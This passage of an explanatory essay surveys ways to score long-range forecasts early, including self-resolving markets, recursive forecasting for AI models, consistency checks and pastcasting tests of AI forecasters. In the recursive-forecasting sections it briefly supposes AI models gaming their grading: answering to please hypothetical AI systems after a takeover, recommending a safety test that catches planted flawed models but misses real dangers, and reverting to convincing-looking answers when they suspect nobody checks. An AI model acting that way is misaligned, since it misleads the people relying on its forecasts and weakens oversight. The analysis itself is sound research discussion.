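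Platforms can make matters worse with their scoring rules. In 2021, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell averaged a person's daily Brier scores over the days a question was actually open. Sempere and Lawsen imagine an event with a 10% chance of happening in two weeks. If it doesn't, the question stays open for a year and resolves as no. When the event happens, the forecasts from those two weeks determine the whole score, but otherwise they count for only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who says *p* for two weeks and zero afterwards has an expected penalty of

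0.1(1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52)*p*²,

which is lowest at *p* = 74%. Someone who believes 10% should therefore say 74%. The remedy is to give each day the same weight whether or not the question closes early, as Metaculus already did. Good Judgment told the researchers that it knew about the flaw and that its superforecasters worked on a separate platform with a proper rule. The platforms may have changed their rules since.

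Prizes for the top few places also reward exaggeration, especially when there are few questions. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which one forecaster knew the true probabilities and competed against 30 others. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when answering honestly, and 17.3% of the time when distorting the answers to two questions. Sempere and Lawsen suggest using more questions, or awarding prizes by lottery with more tickets for better scores.

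### Paying on the last forecast in a market

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that can pay forecasters without waiting for the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market has a small, fixed probability of closing. The last few forecasters get a flat fee, and everyone else's payment depends on whether they moved the forecast towards the final one.

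If the forecast was *p*₀ before someone arrived, they changed it to *p*, and the market closed at *r*, their payment is

*r* ln(*p*/*p*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*₀)).

Someone who raises the forecast from 40% to 60% earns 0.16 units if the market closes at 70%, earns nothing if it closes at 50%, and loses 0.16 units if it closes at 30%. Anyone who leaves the forecast unchanged earns nothing, so this method weakens the lazy equilibrium found in reciprocal scoring, in which everyone repeats the same number.

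The organiser chooses *k*, the number of people who get the flat fee, and *T*, the average number paid by the formula. The market then has a 1/(*T* + *k*) chance of closing after each forecast, which is one in 60 if *T* = 50 and *k* = 10. Forecasters don't know when it will close, so in this example each has an 85% chance of being paid by the formula, which gives them a reason to take the question seriously.

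Traders paid on a later forecast have a reason to be honest if the later forecaster knows everything they know and more. Suppose a trader thinks an event has a 60% chance of happening. The later forecast may be higher or lower, but the trader should expect it to be 60% on average. If the trader expected a higher number, their own estimate should already be above 60%.

The trader could still try to mislead later traders. The formula pays more when two forecasts agree on a probability close to 0 or 100% than on one near 50%, so a trader who believes 60% might claim 80% in the hope of raising everyone else's forecasts. This works if the market closes soon afterwards, but not if enough new information arrives before it closes.

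In the example below, the forecast was 50% before the trader arrived. Later forecasters assume a report of 80% is sincere, and each receives an independent clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time.

| New clues before the market closes | Expected final forecast after saying 80% | Expected payment for saying 80% | Expected payment for saying 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 0.163 | 0.020 |
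| 10 | 66% | 0.002 | 0.020 |
| 30 | 61% | −0.073 | 0.020 |

With one new clue, lying pays eight times as much as honesty, but with ten, honesty pays more. Smaller exaggerations take more clues to become unprofitable. The last *k* people get a flat fee because too little information arrives after them for the formula to keep them honest. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if *k* is large enough.

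### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that forecasters are perfectly rational, care only about their expected payment and start from the same prior beliefs. Each must also bring a minimum amount of new information, and their clues must be independent given the outcome. Srinivasan and colleagues note that most of these assumptions are standard in the theory of ordinary prediction markets. They leave for later work the case in which people must spend effort to learn anything.

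Independence is the hardest condition to meet for questions about AI in 2040, because traders who have all studied the same trends add little to what the first one knew. As with proxy scoring, a trader who noticed a shared mistake would then lose by pointing it out. The market might also close within a week, so its final forecast could combine what people know now but nothing they will learn in the 2030s.

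Manipulation is another concern, since an AI company, for example, might want investors to see a high forecast. In an ordinary market, someone who sees manipulators push the price too high can bet against them and be confident of collecting when the question resolves. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams point out that traders in a self-resolving market can't have this confidence. If the market pays everyone according to its closing price, a manipulator can determine the rewards by controlling that price.

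Closing at random makes manipulation harder but not impossible. If five of 50 traders are manipulators and the order is random, there is a 10% chance that one of them will be last. Manipulators can also influence the honest traders who follow them. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several late forecasts to make payments less erratic, or putting trusted forecasters at the end. The second option again requires the organiser to decide whom to trust.

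Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, replace the final forecast with evidence that traders submit. Their main example is a market for predicting which language model is better at some task. Traders contribute test questions, and the market closes once it has a set number of them. The more questions a model answers correctly, the more likely the market is to resolve in its favour. This gives traders something outside their own opinions to predict. But the method suits questions that people could settle today with enough work, and no evidence available now can settle what AI will do in 2040.

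### Laboratory tests of self-resolving markets

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams tested a simpler version in 2017, before Srinivasan and colleagues published their design. Six people took part in ten rounds, estimating the share of black balls in a virtual urn. In each round, three traded in an ordinary market and three in a self-resolving one. Every minute they learned the colour of a randomly drawn ball, until they had seen five. The markets then closed at a moment the traders couldn't predict. The ordinary market paid according to the true share of black balls, and the self-resolving one according to its own final price.

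The average squared error was 0.012 in the self-resolving markets and 0.033 in the ordinary ones. Most of the gap came from one round, in which the ordinary market closed at 72% when the true share was 28%. Without it, the averages are 0.013 and 0.014. The researchers say the experiment was too small to establish whether the two kinds of market differ. It does show that traders can coordinate on answering the question itself when nothing forces them to. One participant saw no obvious alternative to using the samples and assuming everyone else was too. The instructions may have encouraged this by telling people that the price represented the market's judgement in light of the samples.

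Ahlstrom-Vij's *Self-resolving Information Markets* reports a larger online follow-up in which the two kinds of market were almost equally accurate. Lehmann is sceptical because very few participants passed the comprehension check. If people didn't realise the markets paid differently, they had no reason to trade differently. Lehmann also describes an experiment by Slamka and colleagues (2012) with 78 people, in which three self-resolving designs all did slightly worse than an ordinary market. None of these designs beat chance on yes-or-no questions, so the participants may have had little knowledge for any market to collect.

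A self-resolving market in an urn experiment has three advantages that forecasts about AI in 2040 lack: everyone understands the question, new evidence arrives every minute, and nobody outside the experiment cares about the price.

### Recursive forecasting for AI models

AI models could have a similar problem with delayed rewards. Developers can train a model to forecast next week's events by rewarding correct forecasts, but they can't wait three years to reward each forecast about a distant event. If they grade long-range forecasts on how convincing they look, the model may learn to be convincing instead of accurate.

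*Recursive forecasting* (Arun, 2026), a proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests breaking a long forecast into short steps. The method is meant for a model that can forecast well but responds only to rewards it will get soon. At each step, the model predicts the forecast it will give at the next step. Only the last forecast is compared with the actual outcome.

Arun's example is an election on 7 November. Suppose the model gives a candidate a 60% chance in August, 65% in September and 80% in October, and the candidate wins. With Brier scoring, the penalties are:

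- August: (0.60 − 0.65)² = 0.0025, known in September
- September: (0.65 − 0.80)² = 0.0225, known in October
- October: (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04, known after the election

The argument for honesty works backwards from the election. In October, the model does best to give its true belief. In September, it does best to give the average of the forecasts it might make in October, which should be its true belief in September. The same reasoning applies in August. Each forecast earns its reward within a month, and the earlier forecasts are still tied to the election result through the later ones.

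A bias that affects every step adds up along the chain. Suppose the true chance is 50%, no news is expected, and the model is biased toward optimistic answers, so it adds five percentage points to the forecast it would otherwise give. It also correctly predicts that its later versions will do the same.

| Month | What the model expects the next grade to be based on | What it says |
|---|---|---|
| October | 50%, the true chance | 55% |
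| September | 55%, its October forecast | 60% |
| August | 60%, its September forecast | 65% |

The August forecast is 15 points too high but misses the September forecast by only five, so the early scores alone would show a small error. Under the logarithmic score, the same preference would multiply small probabilities at each step, so Arun describes the growth as exponential.

A mistake that enters only once doesn't grow this way. If the model misunderstands the election and its October forecast is therefore five points too high, its August forecast will also be five points too high. Arun expects training to reduce the biases that do build up, because every step produces an error that training can penalise. That is plausible for three-month chains, which developers can repeat on many questions. A chain from now to 2032 with yearly steps would have six forecasts, and developers couldn't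 compare any of them with reality until the end.

The method resembles temporal-difference learning, a standard way of training AI systems to estimate how well a task will turn out before it is finished. After each step, the system moves its old estimate part of the way towards its new one:

new value = *V*(*s*) + *α*[*r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)].

Here *V*(*s*) is the estimate in the current situation, *V*(*s*′) is the estimate in the next one, *r* is any reward received between them, *γ* is how much future rewards count and *α* sets the size of the adjustment. In the election example, *r* is zero before the result and *γ* is one. If *α* is 0.1, a rise from 60% in August to 65% in September would move the August estimate to 60.5%. Temporal-difference learning uses these corrections to improve a system's estimates. Recursive forecasting is mainly meant to give a capable model a reason to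 report its best estimate, and it might work with little further training if the model believes what it is told about how it will be rewarded.

### When recursive forecasting would fail

Arun considers the final comparison with reality essential, because without it a model could give any forecasts that were consistent with each other. Relying on that comparison makes the method unreliable for forecasting whether AI systems will take control from people. A model might reason that after a takeover the AI systems in charge would decide its reward, and so give the answers it expected them to prefer. Arun suggests using the method mainly for events that will resolve well before any takeover.

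Even when people stay in control, they may measure the wrong thing. If they ask an AI which safety test will work best and score its answer by how many deliberately flawed models each test catches, the AI has an incentive to recommend a test that catches those models, even if it would miss real dangers.

Forecasts must also not change the outcome much. Arun imagines several AI companies asking a model whether their competitors will remain cautious. The model predicts that the competitors will speed up, so each company speeds up to avoid falling behind, and the forecast comes true because the companies believed it. Any influential forecast carries this risk, but the risk is greater if the model can also act in the world between forecasts.

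The model also has to expect developers to calculate the later rewards. If it suspects it's in a test where nobody will, it may go back to giving answers that look good. And the method wouldn't help with a model whose goal is something other than reward, such as pleasing the person asking.

### Evidence from real questions

Nobody appears to have tested self-resolving markets or recursive forecasting on real questions that take several years to resolve. Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments on their market, and Arun's proposal includes none.

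Long Bets pays according to what happened, so the multi-year bets it has settled provide no evidence about paying on later forecasts. The Long Now Foundation's *long bets 02013 update* (2013) lists three of them, including one on whether Russia would lead the world in software. Lehmann describes a closer case, involving markets on whether psychology experiments would replicate. The replications took much longer than planned, so the organisers paid traders according to the final market prices. None of the participating psychologists objected, but they had traded believing that the replication results would decide their payments. The case therefore doesn't show how they would have behaved if they had known that prices would be used instead.

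Researchers could use forecasts that platforms have already stored to test whether a later forecast is a useful early score. For questions that took five years to resolve, they could score each person's first forecast against the crowd forecast a year later, then check whether the people with the best scores were also closest to the outcomes. This would be quick to do, but it would not show whether people stay honest when their pay depends on the later forecast.

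## Are self-consistent forecasters more accurate?

A consistency check uses only the forecaster's own answers, whereas proxy scores, reciprocal scoring and self-resolving markets all compare the forecaster with somebody else. If two of the forecaster's answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. An organiser can detect the contradiction the same day, even for a question about 2040, and nobody loses points for disagreeing with the crowd.

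For consistency to work as an early score, consistent forecasters must tend to be more accurate. Ho and colleagues found such a link among people, using a questionnaire about the rules of probability. Most research on contradictions between actual forecasts has used AI models. A model can answer thousands of related questions in separate sessions with no memory of earlier answers, whereas a person would soon notice that two questions were opposites and make the answers consistent.

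### From broken rules to absurd worlds

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed testing AI models by checking whether their answers are consistent. The method is meant for tasks where people can't mark the answers, either because the model is better than any human or because nobody knows the truth yet. In one example, a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. To be consistent, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives less, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

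GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's models at the time, often failed such tests. For example, they sometimes predicted that a sporting record would get worse from one year to the next, which a record can't do.

The researchers also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. On a board without pawns, rotating the position doesn't affect a player's chances, but it changed the engine's estimate of them by up to 69%. Such failures were rare, and they became rarer when the engine had more time to search, so greater skill went with greater consistency here.

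*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to ten checks. The simplest is negation, which requires the chances of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%. Implication, the rule in the World Cup example, requires that if one event guarantees another, the second is at least as likely as the first.

Conditional checks are stricter. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that the United States will pass a certain AI law before 2028, and a 50% chance that Canada will adopt a national AI policy if the US law passes. The chance of both must be 40% × 50% = 20%. An answer of 30% would pass the simpler test that both events together can't be more likely than the US law alone, but it contradicts the other two answers.

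A set of forecasts can also obey every rule and still make no sense. *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, published by FutureSearch, which sells AI-generated forecasts, gives the example of a model that puts the chance of Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine at 8%, and the chance of it invading Austria at 7%. These numbers break no rule, because Austria is one of those countries and 7 is less than 8. But they imply that if Russia invades any of those countries, there is an 88% chance that Austria will be among them. No formula can detect this kind of error, because recognising it takes knowledge of the world.

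### How to measure a contradiction

Some contradictions are worse than others, so researchers need a common scale. The usual one treats probabilities as betting prices. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. At those prices, the forecaster would pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Someone who sells the forecaster both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever happens, and that guaranteed profit of 10 cents measures the size of the contradiction.

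A set of bets that guarantees a profit, like this one, is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that probabilities for a finite set of events are consistent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), by the economist Isaiah Andrews, proposes testing AI models by the size of the best Dutch book against them.

Paleka and colleagues use a version in which prices move as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from *p*₀ to *p* earns ln(*p*/*p*₀) if the event happens and ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*₀)) if it doesn't. Their arbitrage metric is the largest profit that a trader can be sure of making by moving the prices to a consistent set. If the forecaster gives an event a probability of *a* and its opposite a probability of *b*, that profit is

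−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

For 50% and 60%, the trader's profit is −2 ln(√0.20 + √0.30), or about 0.010. The trader makes it by moving the two prices to about 45% and 55%. If the event happens, they lose 0.106 on the first price and gain 0.117 on the second. If it doesn't, they gain 0.096 on the first and lose 0.086 on the second, which is the same profit apart from rounding.

The researchers counted a set of forecasts as failing a check if the sure profit was at least 0.01, so this example is right at the threshold. The metric is stricter near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but the sure profit is 0.057, because raising a forecast from 1% to even 5% changes the odds a lot.

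Their second measure, which they call frequentist, compares the size of a contradiction with the random variation expected from a forecaster who simulates the future many times and counts how often each event happens.

### Do consistent models forecast better?

To compare consistency with accuracy, Paleka and colleagues needed questions that had already resolved. They took 242 from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and had a language model write 1,000 more from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024. Another language model turned them into sets of related questions, 500 for each check.

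The forecasters were models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, some tested both with and without instructions to reason step by step. One of the better ones, o1-mini, failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs. These models are now several generations old, so how consistent they were is mainly of historical interest.

Averaged over all ten checks, the frequentist measure had a correlation of 0.85 with the Brier score on the platform questions, and the arbitrage metric had a correlation of 0.49 on the news questions. The other two combinations of measure and question set gave 0.62 and 0.66. These positive correlations mean that models with larger contradictions tended to be less accurate. The table gives the results for the arbitrage metric, where A and B are events.

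| Check | What it requires | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words gets the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Implication | If A guarantees B, B is at least as likely | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And–or | A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | "A and B" stays within the limits that A and B set | 0.68 | 0.54 |
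| Or | "A or B" stays within the limits that A and B set | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | "A and B" equals A times "B if A" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | A equals the weighted average of "A if B" and "A if not B" | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The two conditional checks were the best predictors of accuracy on both sets of questions. Several others barely predicted it, and on the news questions the models that did best on the negation check tended to be slightly less accurate. The 0.92 correlation is the highest of 40 the researchers calculated for individual checks, so it probably overstates the link, but the correlation for the same check was still 0.71 on the other questions.

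The analysis covers only 14 forecasters on the platform questions and 12 on the news questions. Several were the same model with different instructions, so they weren't independent. Even if they had been, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.58 to 0.95 on the platform questions, where the measured value was 0.85, and could be zero on the news questions, where it was 0.49.

Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. Very weak models tend to be both inaccurate and inconsistent, so including them would have made the link look stronger. The researchers also acknowledge that part of the link arises because better models are both more accurate and more consistent. They checked how well the models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, predicted their forecasting accuracy, and found correlations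 of 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. Consistency predicted accuracy somewhat better, at least on the combined measures.

In a newer study, *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found an even closer match on a much narrower task. They showed 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a stock's returns over the past 60 trading days and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. Each model then gave a probability for each of the 14 possible combinations of ranges, using a separate session for each one.

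In one case, a model gave a 40.00% chance to one range, 38.33% to the next and 81.67% to the two together, although the two parts add up to only 78.33%. A bettor who divides $1 of stakes equally among the three bets makes a sure profit of 1.1 cents. Andrews and Sarkar show that the same figure limits how accurate the forecasts can be, since at least one of the three must be at least 1.1 percentage points away from the true chance.

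The 15 models' rankings by consistency and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. Consistency also separated the models much more clearly than accuracy did. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in consistency and only 32 in accuracy. The sure profit varied about a hundredfold between models, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

These results may be weak evidence about forecasts of world events. A model that correctly counts how often past returns fell in each range will be perfectly consistent, and probably about as accurate as any other forecaster, since next-day returns are hard to predict. The most consistent model was GPT-OSS-120B, a freely downloadable OpenAI model from August 2025, well ahead of some much newer models. The training data of some other models might also have included the outcomes. A model that had memorized every answer would be perfectly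 accurate and consistent, so memorization could strengthen the link between consistency and accuracy without any forecasting skill.

Small changes in how the questions were asked also had a large effect on GPT-OSS-120B's consistency. Adding a note saying the user's gut feeling was "around 70%" greatly increased its contradictions, while showing it all 14 questions at once almost eliminated them. An organiser comparing forecasters by consistency therefore has to ask everyone in exactly the same way.

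### Consistency on questions years away

Researchers can measure consistency at any horizon. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead. The average sure profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, compared with 0.002 for questions about the next day. The longer-range questions had more complicated wording, which could explain some of the increase. Nobody knows the outcomes yet, so these results don't show whether consistency predicts accuracy at those horizons.

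Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks built from 900 questions that resolve by 2028, some of them about AI policy. They describe the set as a prototype for long-term testing and report results for GPT-4o. An organiser can score a new model on these checks today. In 2028, researchers will be able to find out whether the more consistent models were also more accurate, if someone has stored forecasts from enough of them.

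### Do the forecasts make sense together?

FutureSearch has tried to measure the kind of error in the Austria example. An AI reviewer goes through a forecaster's answers in date order, looks for groups that don't fit together and revises them. In that example, it would raise the 8% a little and lower the 7% a lot. The company measures consistency by how many percentage points the reviewer changes each forecast on average. A low number means that the forecasts already mostly fit together.

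FutureSearch tested this in 2026 on nine AI agents, which are models that search and read web pages before answering. Each agent forecast the same 1,430 yes-or-no questions about events that had already happened, using only web pages from before the outcome. The reviewer changed the forecasts of the most accurate agent, built on Claude Opus 5, by an average of 0.96 points, and those of the least accurate, built on Claude Sonnet 5, by an average of 2.04 points. Across all nine agents, the consistency and accuracy rankings had a correlation of 0.85.

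Consistency also separated more pairs of agents than Brier scores did, 26 of 36 compared with 22. This only shows that consistency is a less noisy measure, and a precise measure can still rank forecasters in the wrong order. The evidence that it tracks accuracy comes from the correlation. With nine agents, the true correlation could be from about 0.4 to 0.97, and some of the nine used the same model with different software. The company also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a product that includes the reviewer.

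How much the reviewer changes a forecast also depends on its own judgment of what is plausible, so this measure is partly a proxy score with one AI model in place of the crowd. Almost everyone agrees that Russia is unlikely to pick Austria, but sensible people disagree about which combinations of events are absurd for AI in 2032. A forecaster with unusual but correct views could therefore get a poor score. The purely logical checks don't have this problem.

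As FutureSearch argues, nothing in the calculation favours 30-day questions over 30-year ones, but the evidence linking consistency to accuracy comes from questions that resolved within weeks or months. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports results for forecasts made 30 and 60 days ahead. The company says it wouldn't place "decade-horizon trust in any single number", but considers consistency the best signal available for long-range questions.

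### Does removing contradictions improve forecasts?

If inconsistent forecasters are less accurate, making their forecasts consistent might improve their accuracy. For rules such as negation and implication, replacing the forecasts with the nearest consistent set never worsens their total Brier score.

But making forecasts consistent can still worsen the one that someone cares about. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, and the nearest consistent answer is 45% for both. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the second forecast improves but the first goes from correct to five points too high. If the organiser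 asked the second question only to check the first, the correction has made the forecast they wanted less accurate.

Paleka and colleagues built a system that used this kind of arithmetic to repair forecasts. For each question, it generated related ones, asked GPT-4o-mini for forecasts on all of them and moved the original forecast to the value that a trader exploiting the contradictions would choose. For two wordings of the same question, this amounts to averaging the answers' log odds. The repaired forecasts did better on the check used to repair them, and repeating the process helped further. But neither their results on other checks nor their accuracy reliably improved.

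FutureSearch had more success with its reviewer, which uses judgement as well as arithmetic. Its repairs improved the Brier scores of all nine agents by between 0.0003 and 0.0031, though only four of the gains were statistically significant. Less consistent agents tended to gain more. FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast* explains that most questions had no related ones to compare with, so the reviewer left those forecasts unchanged. On the forecasts it changed, the average gain was 0.0048. These improvements are small, but only about 0.003 separated the second-placed agent from the fourth.

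Yuan and colleagues reported a much larger gain. They started with forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the web. For each question, another model wrote several related ones: its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of stricter and looser versions. GPT-5.1 answered each one separately and gave its reasons. Even the probabilities it gave for a question and its opposite, which should total 100%, typically missed that total by about 22 points.

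The researchers then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts and reasons in a group and produce a revised probability for each question. The training rewarded accuracy on questions that had already resolved, consistency within each group, and staying close to the original forecasts. They tested it on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a public test for AI forecasters, all published after the models' training data ended. The Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138.

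They also tried removing parts of the method and using simpler alternatives. In the table, negative numbers are improvements over the original forecasts, and the last column covers groups of forecasts that should add up to 100%.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| No reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Ten answers to the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
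| Plain average of ten answers to the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 as the reviser | −5.8% | −18% |
| Nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Trained reviser, but without the reasons | −2.7% | −82% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent, without the reasons | +4.0% | −100% |

The reasons made the most difference, and without them the gain fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. Each time GPT-5.1 answers a question, it may find different articles or use different arguments, and a model given all of them can combine the evidence. The 2025 repair system had only the probabilities, so it could detect when two of them conflicted but had little basis for deciding which to change.

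Consistency added nothing detectable to accuracy. The method did just as well when the researchers removed the reward for consistency, and almost as well when they replaced the related questions with repeated answers to the original one. The difference between the full method and a plain average of ten answers was not statistically significant. The two methods that eliminated every contradiction were among the least accurate, and one of them made the forecasts worse. This experiment therefore gives little reason to think that making a forecaster consistent will make it more accurate. Yuan and colleagues also value consistency apart from accuracy, because people find it hard to act on forecasts that conflict.

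Consistency may be a less reliable early score once forecasters are rewarded for it. The correlations between consistency and accuracy come from comparing models that, as far as anyone knows, weren't trained to pass consistency checks. Among those models, consistency may be a sign of general ability. If developers began training models to pass the checks, or an organiser began paying people for consistent answers, forecasters could improve their scores by adjusting their probabilities to agree with each other, without learning anything about the world. Paleka and colleagues warn of this risk and suggest having an adversary choose the checks that a forecaster is most likely to fail.

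### Consistent and wrong

A useless forecaster can pass some consistency checks, as critics point out, but not all of them. FutureSearch says that a forecaster who answered 50% to everything would be perfectly consistent, but that forecaster would pass only seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten checks, including negation, paraphrase and implication. The forecaster would fail the "but" check and both conditional checks. For example, if A has a 50% chance, and B has a 50% chance if A happens, then the chance of both must be 25%. Answering 50% to that as well lets a trader make a sure profit of 0.069, about seven times the threshold for failure.

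This may be one reason the conditional checks were better guides to accuracy, since a forecaster can't pass them just by being vague. But someone who treats every event as an independent coin flip will pass all ten checks. They would say 50% for A, 50% for B, 25% for both and 75% for at least one. These answers are consistent, but anyone could give them without reading the questions. A consistency score is therefore useful only alongside a check that the forecasts are informative, such as a comparison with historical averages.

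A coherent but false story is harder to catch. Take the two forecasters who gave 70% and 30% to an AI system running a small company for a year without human help by the end of 2032. Suppose an organiser also asks them whether AI systems will be able to complete month-long software projects unaided by the end of 2028. They might answer as follows:

| Question | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
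|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects by 2028 | 90% | 50% |
| Running a company by 2032, if that happens | 75% | 50% |
| Running a company by 2032, if it doesn't | 25% | 10% |
| Running a company by 2032 | 70% | 30% |

Both sets of answers are consistent. For the first forecaster, 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25% = 70%, and for the second, 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%. Each describes a plausible world, one with fast progress and one with slower progress. They can't both be right about 2032, but no consistency check can show which is wrong.

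FutureSearch replies that it is hard for a set of forecasts to be both consistent and wrong, because each forecast has to be defensible on its own and their errors have to be coordinated. This argument is strong for a mixed set of questions about elections, wars and commodity prices, where no single mistake would affect all the answers. It is much weaker for questions about AI, where one misjudgement about the general pace of progress can make dozens of careful answers wrong in the same direction.

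Contradictions between a forecaster's predictions prove a minimum amount of error, but predictions that don't contradict each other can still be wrong by any amount. Consistency checks are therefore better for identifying careless forecasters than for finding the best ones.

Consistency scores can penalise someone for learning. Suppose new results convince the second forecaster that month-long projects by 2028 are 90% likely instead of 50%, but they forget to change their forecast for 2032. Their other answers now imply 46% for 2032 (0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 10%), but their forecast is still 30%. Their consistency score would get worse, even if 90% is closer to the truth. It would be more useful to show them the contradiction and ask which number they want to change.

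## Can AI forecasters be tested on the past?

In pastcasting, a tester gives an AI model a question from the past, lets it read only material published by then, and grades its answer against what has happened since. This gives a score the same day and, unlike a consistency check, compares forecasts with real outcomes. People can rarely take such a test because they remember the news, but a model usually knows nothing about events after its training data ends unless someone shows it.

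### A strike that did not happen

FutureSearch, which ran the consistency comparison of nine agents on questions of this kind, has a series of these tests. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) described the first, which had 299 questions. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) described its successor, BTF-2, which has 1,417.

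One BTF-2 question was whether the Nigerian university lecturers' union would declare a nationwide strike of at least seven days between 15 October and 31 December 2025. FutureSearch posed its questions in October and saved an average of roughly 10,100 web pages about each one. In 2026 it put the questions to AI agents that could search and read only the saved pages. The agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 found that the union had begun a two-week warning strike and that its president was promising a total strike next, and it forecast 72%. FutureSearch's own system gave more weight to progress in the negotiations and forecast 30%. No such strike took place, so the Brier scores were 0.52 and 0.09.

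Across all questions, the Opus 4.6 agent scored 0.131 and the GPT-5.4 agent 0.151 (lower is better). Because the questions and pages stay the same, researchers can change one thing and rerun the test. When Liptay and colleagues gave the models ready-made research summaries and no search tools, Opus 4.6 scored 0.153, worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.141, which showed that its lead had come from finding better evidence rather than judging it better.

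The third edition, BTF-3, has 2,386 questions dated late April or May 2026. According to FutureSearch, the best single model is Claude Opus 5, which scores 0.120, and a combination of several FutureSearch runs scores 0.116. A full run takes hours and costs about $2,000.

Tests like this also need fewer questions than a comparison between two people. On 1,810 BTF-3 questions, FutureSearch found that its system beat an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 by 0.010, give or take 0.003. This implies that the score differences had a standard deviation of about 0.065, compared with the 0.2 assumed in the earlier example with two people. Agents that read the same pages probably make similar forecasts. With a standard deviation of 0.065, detecting a difference of 0.02 takes about 83 questions instead of 784. But that figure is right only if the questions are independent, and they may not be, because they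 all cover the same few months.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, October 2026) introduced another test, FABench. It has 287 questions posed as of 1 July 2026, with deadlines 2 to 184 days later. One is whether the first estimate of the UK's economic growth in the second quarter would exceed 0.6%. Agents can search an archive of 20 million news pages saved before July. They can also search the current web, with another AI model screening out later material. Testers don't have to save pages for each question in advance, so they can build a new set of questions for any past date the archive covers.

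The most accurate agent, built on GPT-6 Astra, had a Brier score of 0.173, against 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. On 54 questions that people also bet on at Polymarket, a prediction market, the three best agents did slightly better than the market price. But on 76 of the 287 questions, the models did worse on average than a forecast of 50%, with or without research.

### Does the model already know the outcome?

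Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* how tests on past events can mislead. The most obvious danger is that the model's training data included the outcome. Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff date, but they mean it as guidance for users, not a guarantee. One version of GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, answered that it had no knowledge of any meeting that year between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October.

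A simple way to check whether a model already knows the outcomes is to test it without search. *WorldReasoner* (2026) reports that accuracy without search declined on questions dated after the training cutoff, so a test that included earlier questions would have overstated the model's skill. Wang and colleagues chose a date after the training cutoffs of all their models, though they had to estimate some of the cutoffs. Their best model scored 0.202 without search, which gives little sign that it knew the outcomes.

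BTF-3 is less clear-cut, because Claude Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026. FutureSearch asked the model about five events from that month that were hard to guess, such as who won Eurovision, and it got all five wrong. Its lead over other models was also no larger on questions that resolved soon after the cutoff, where leaked knowledge should have helped most. The model probably hadn't memorised the answers, but FutureSearch acknowledges that a model trained on the news of spring 2026 may choose better searches, which would make comparisons with older models less fair.

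### Can later news get in through search?

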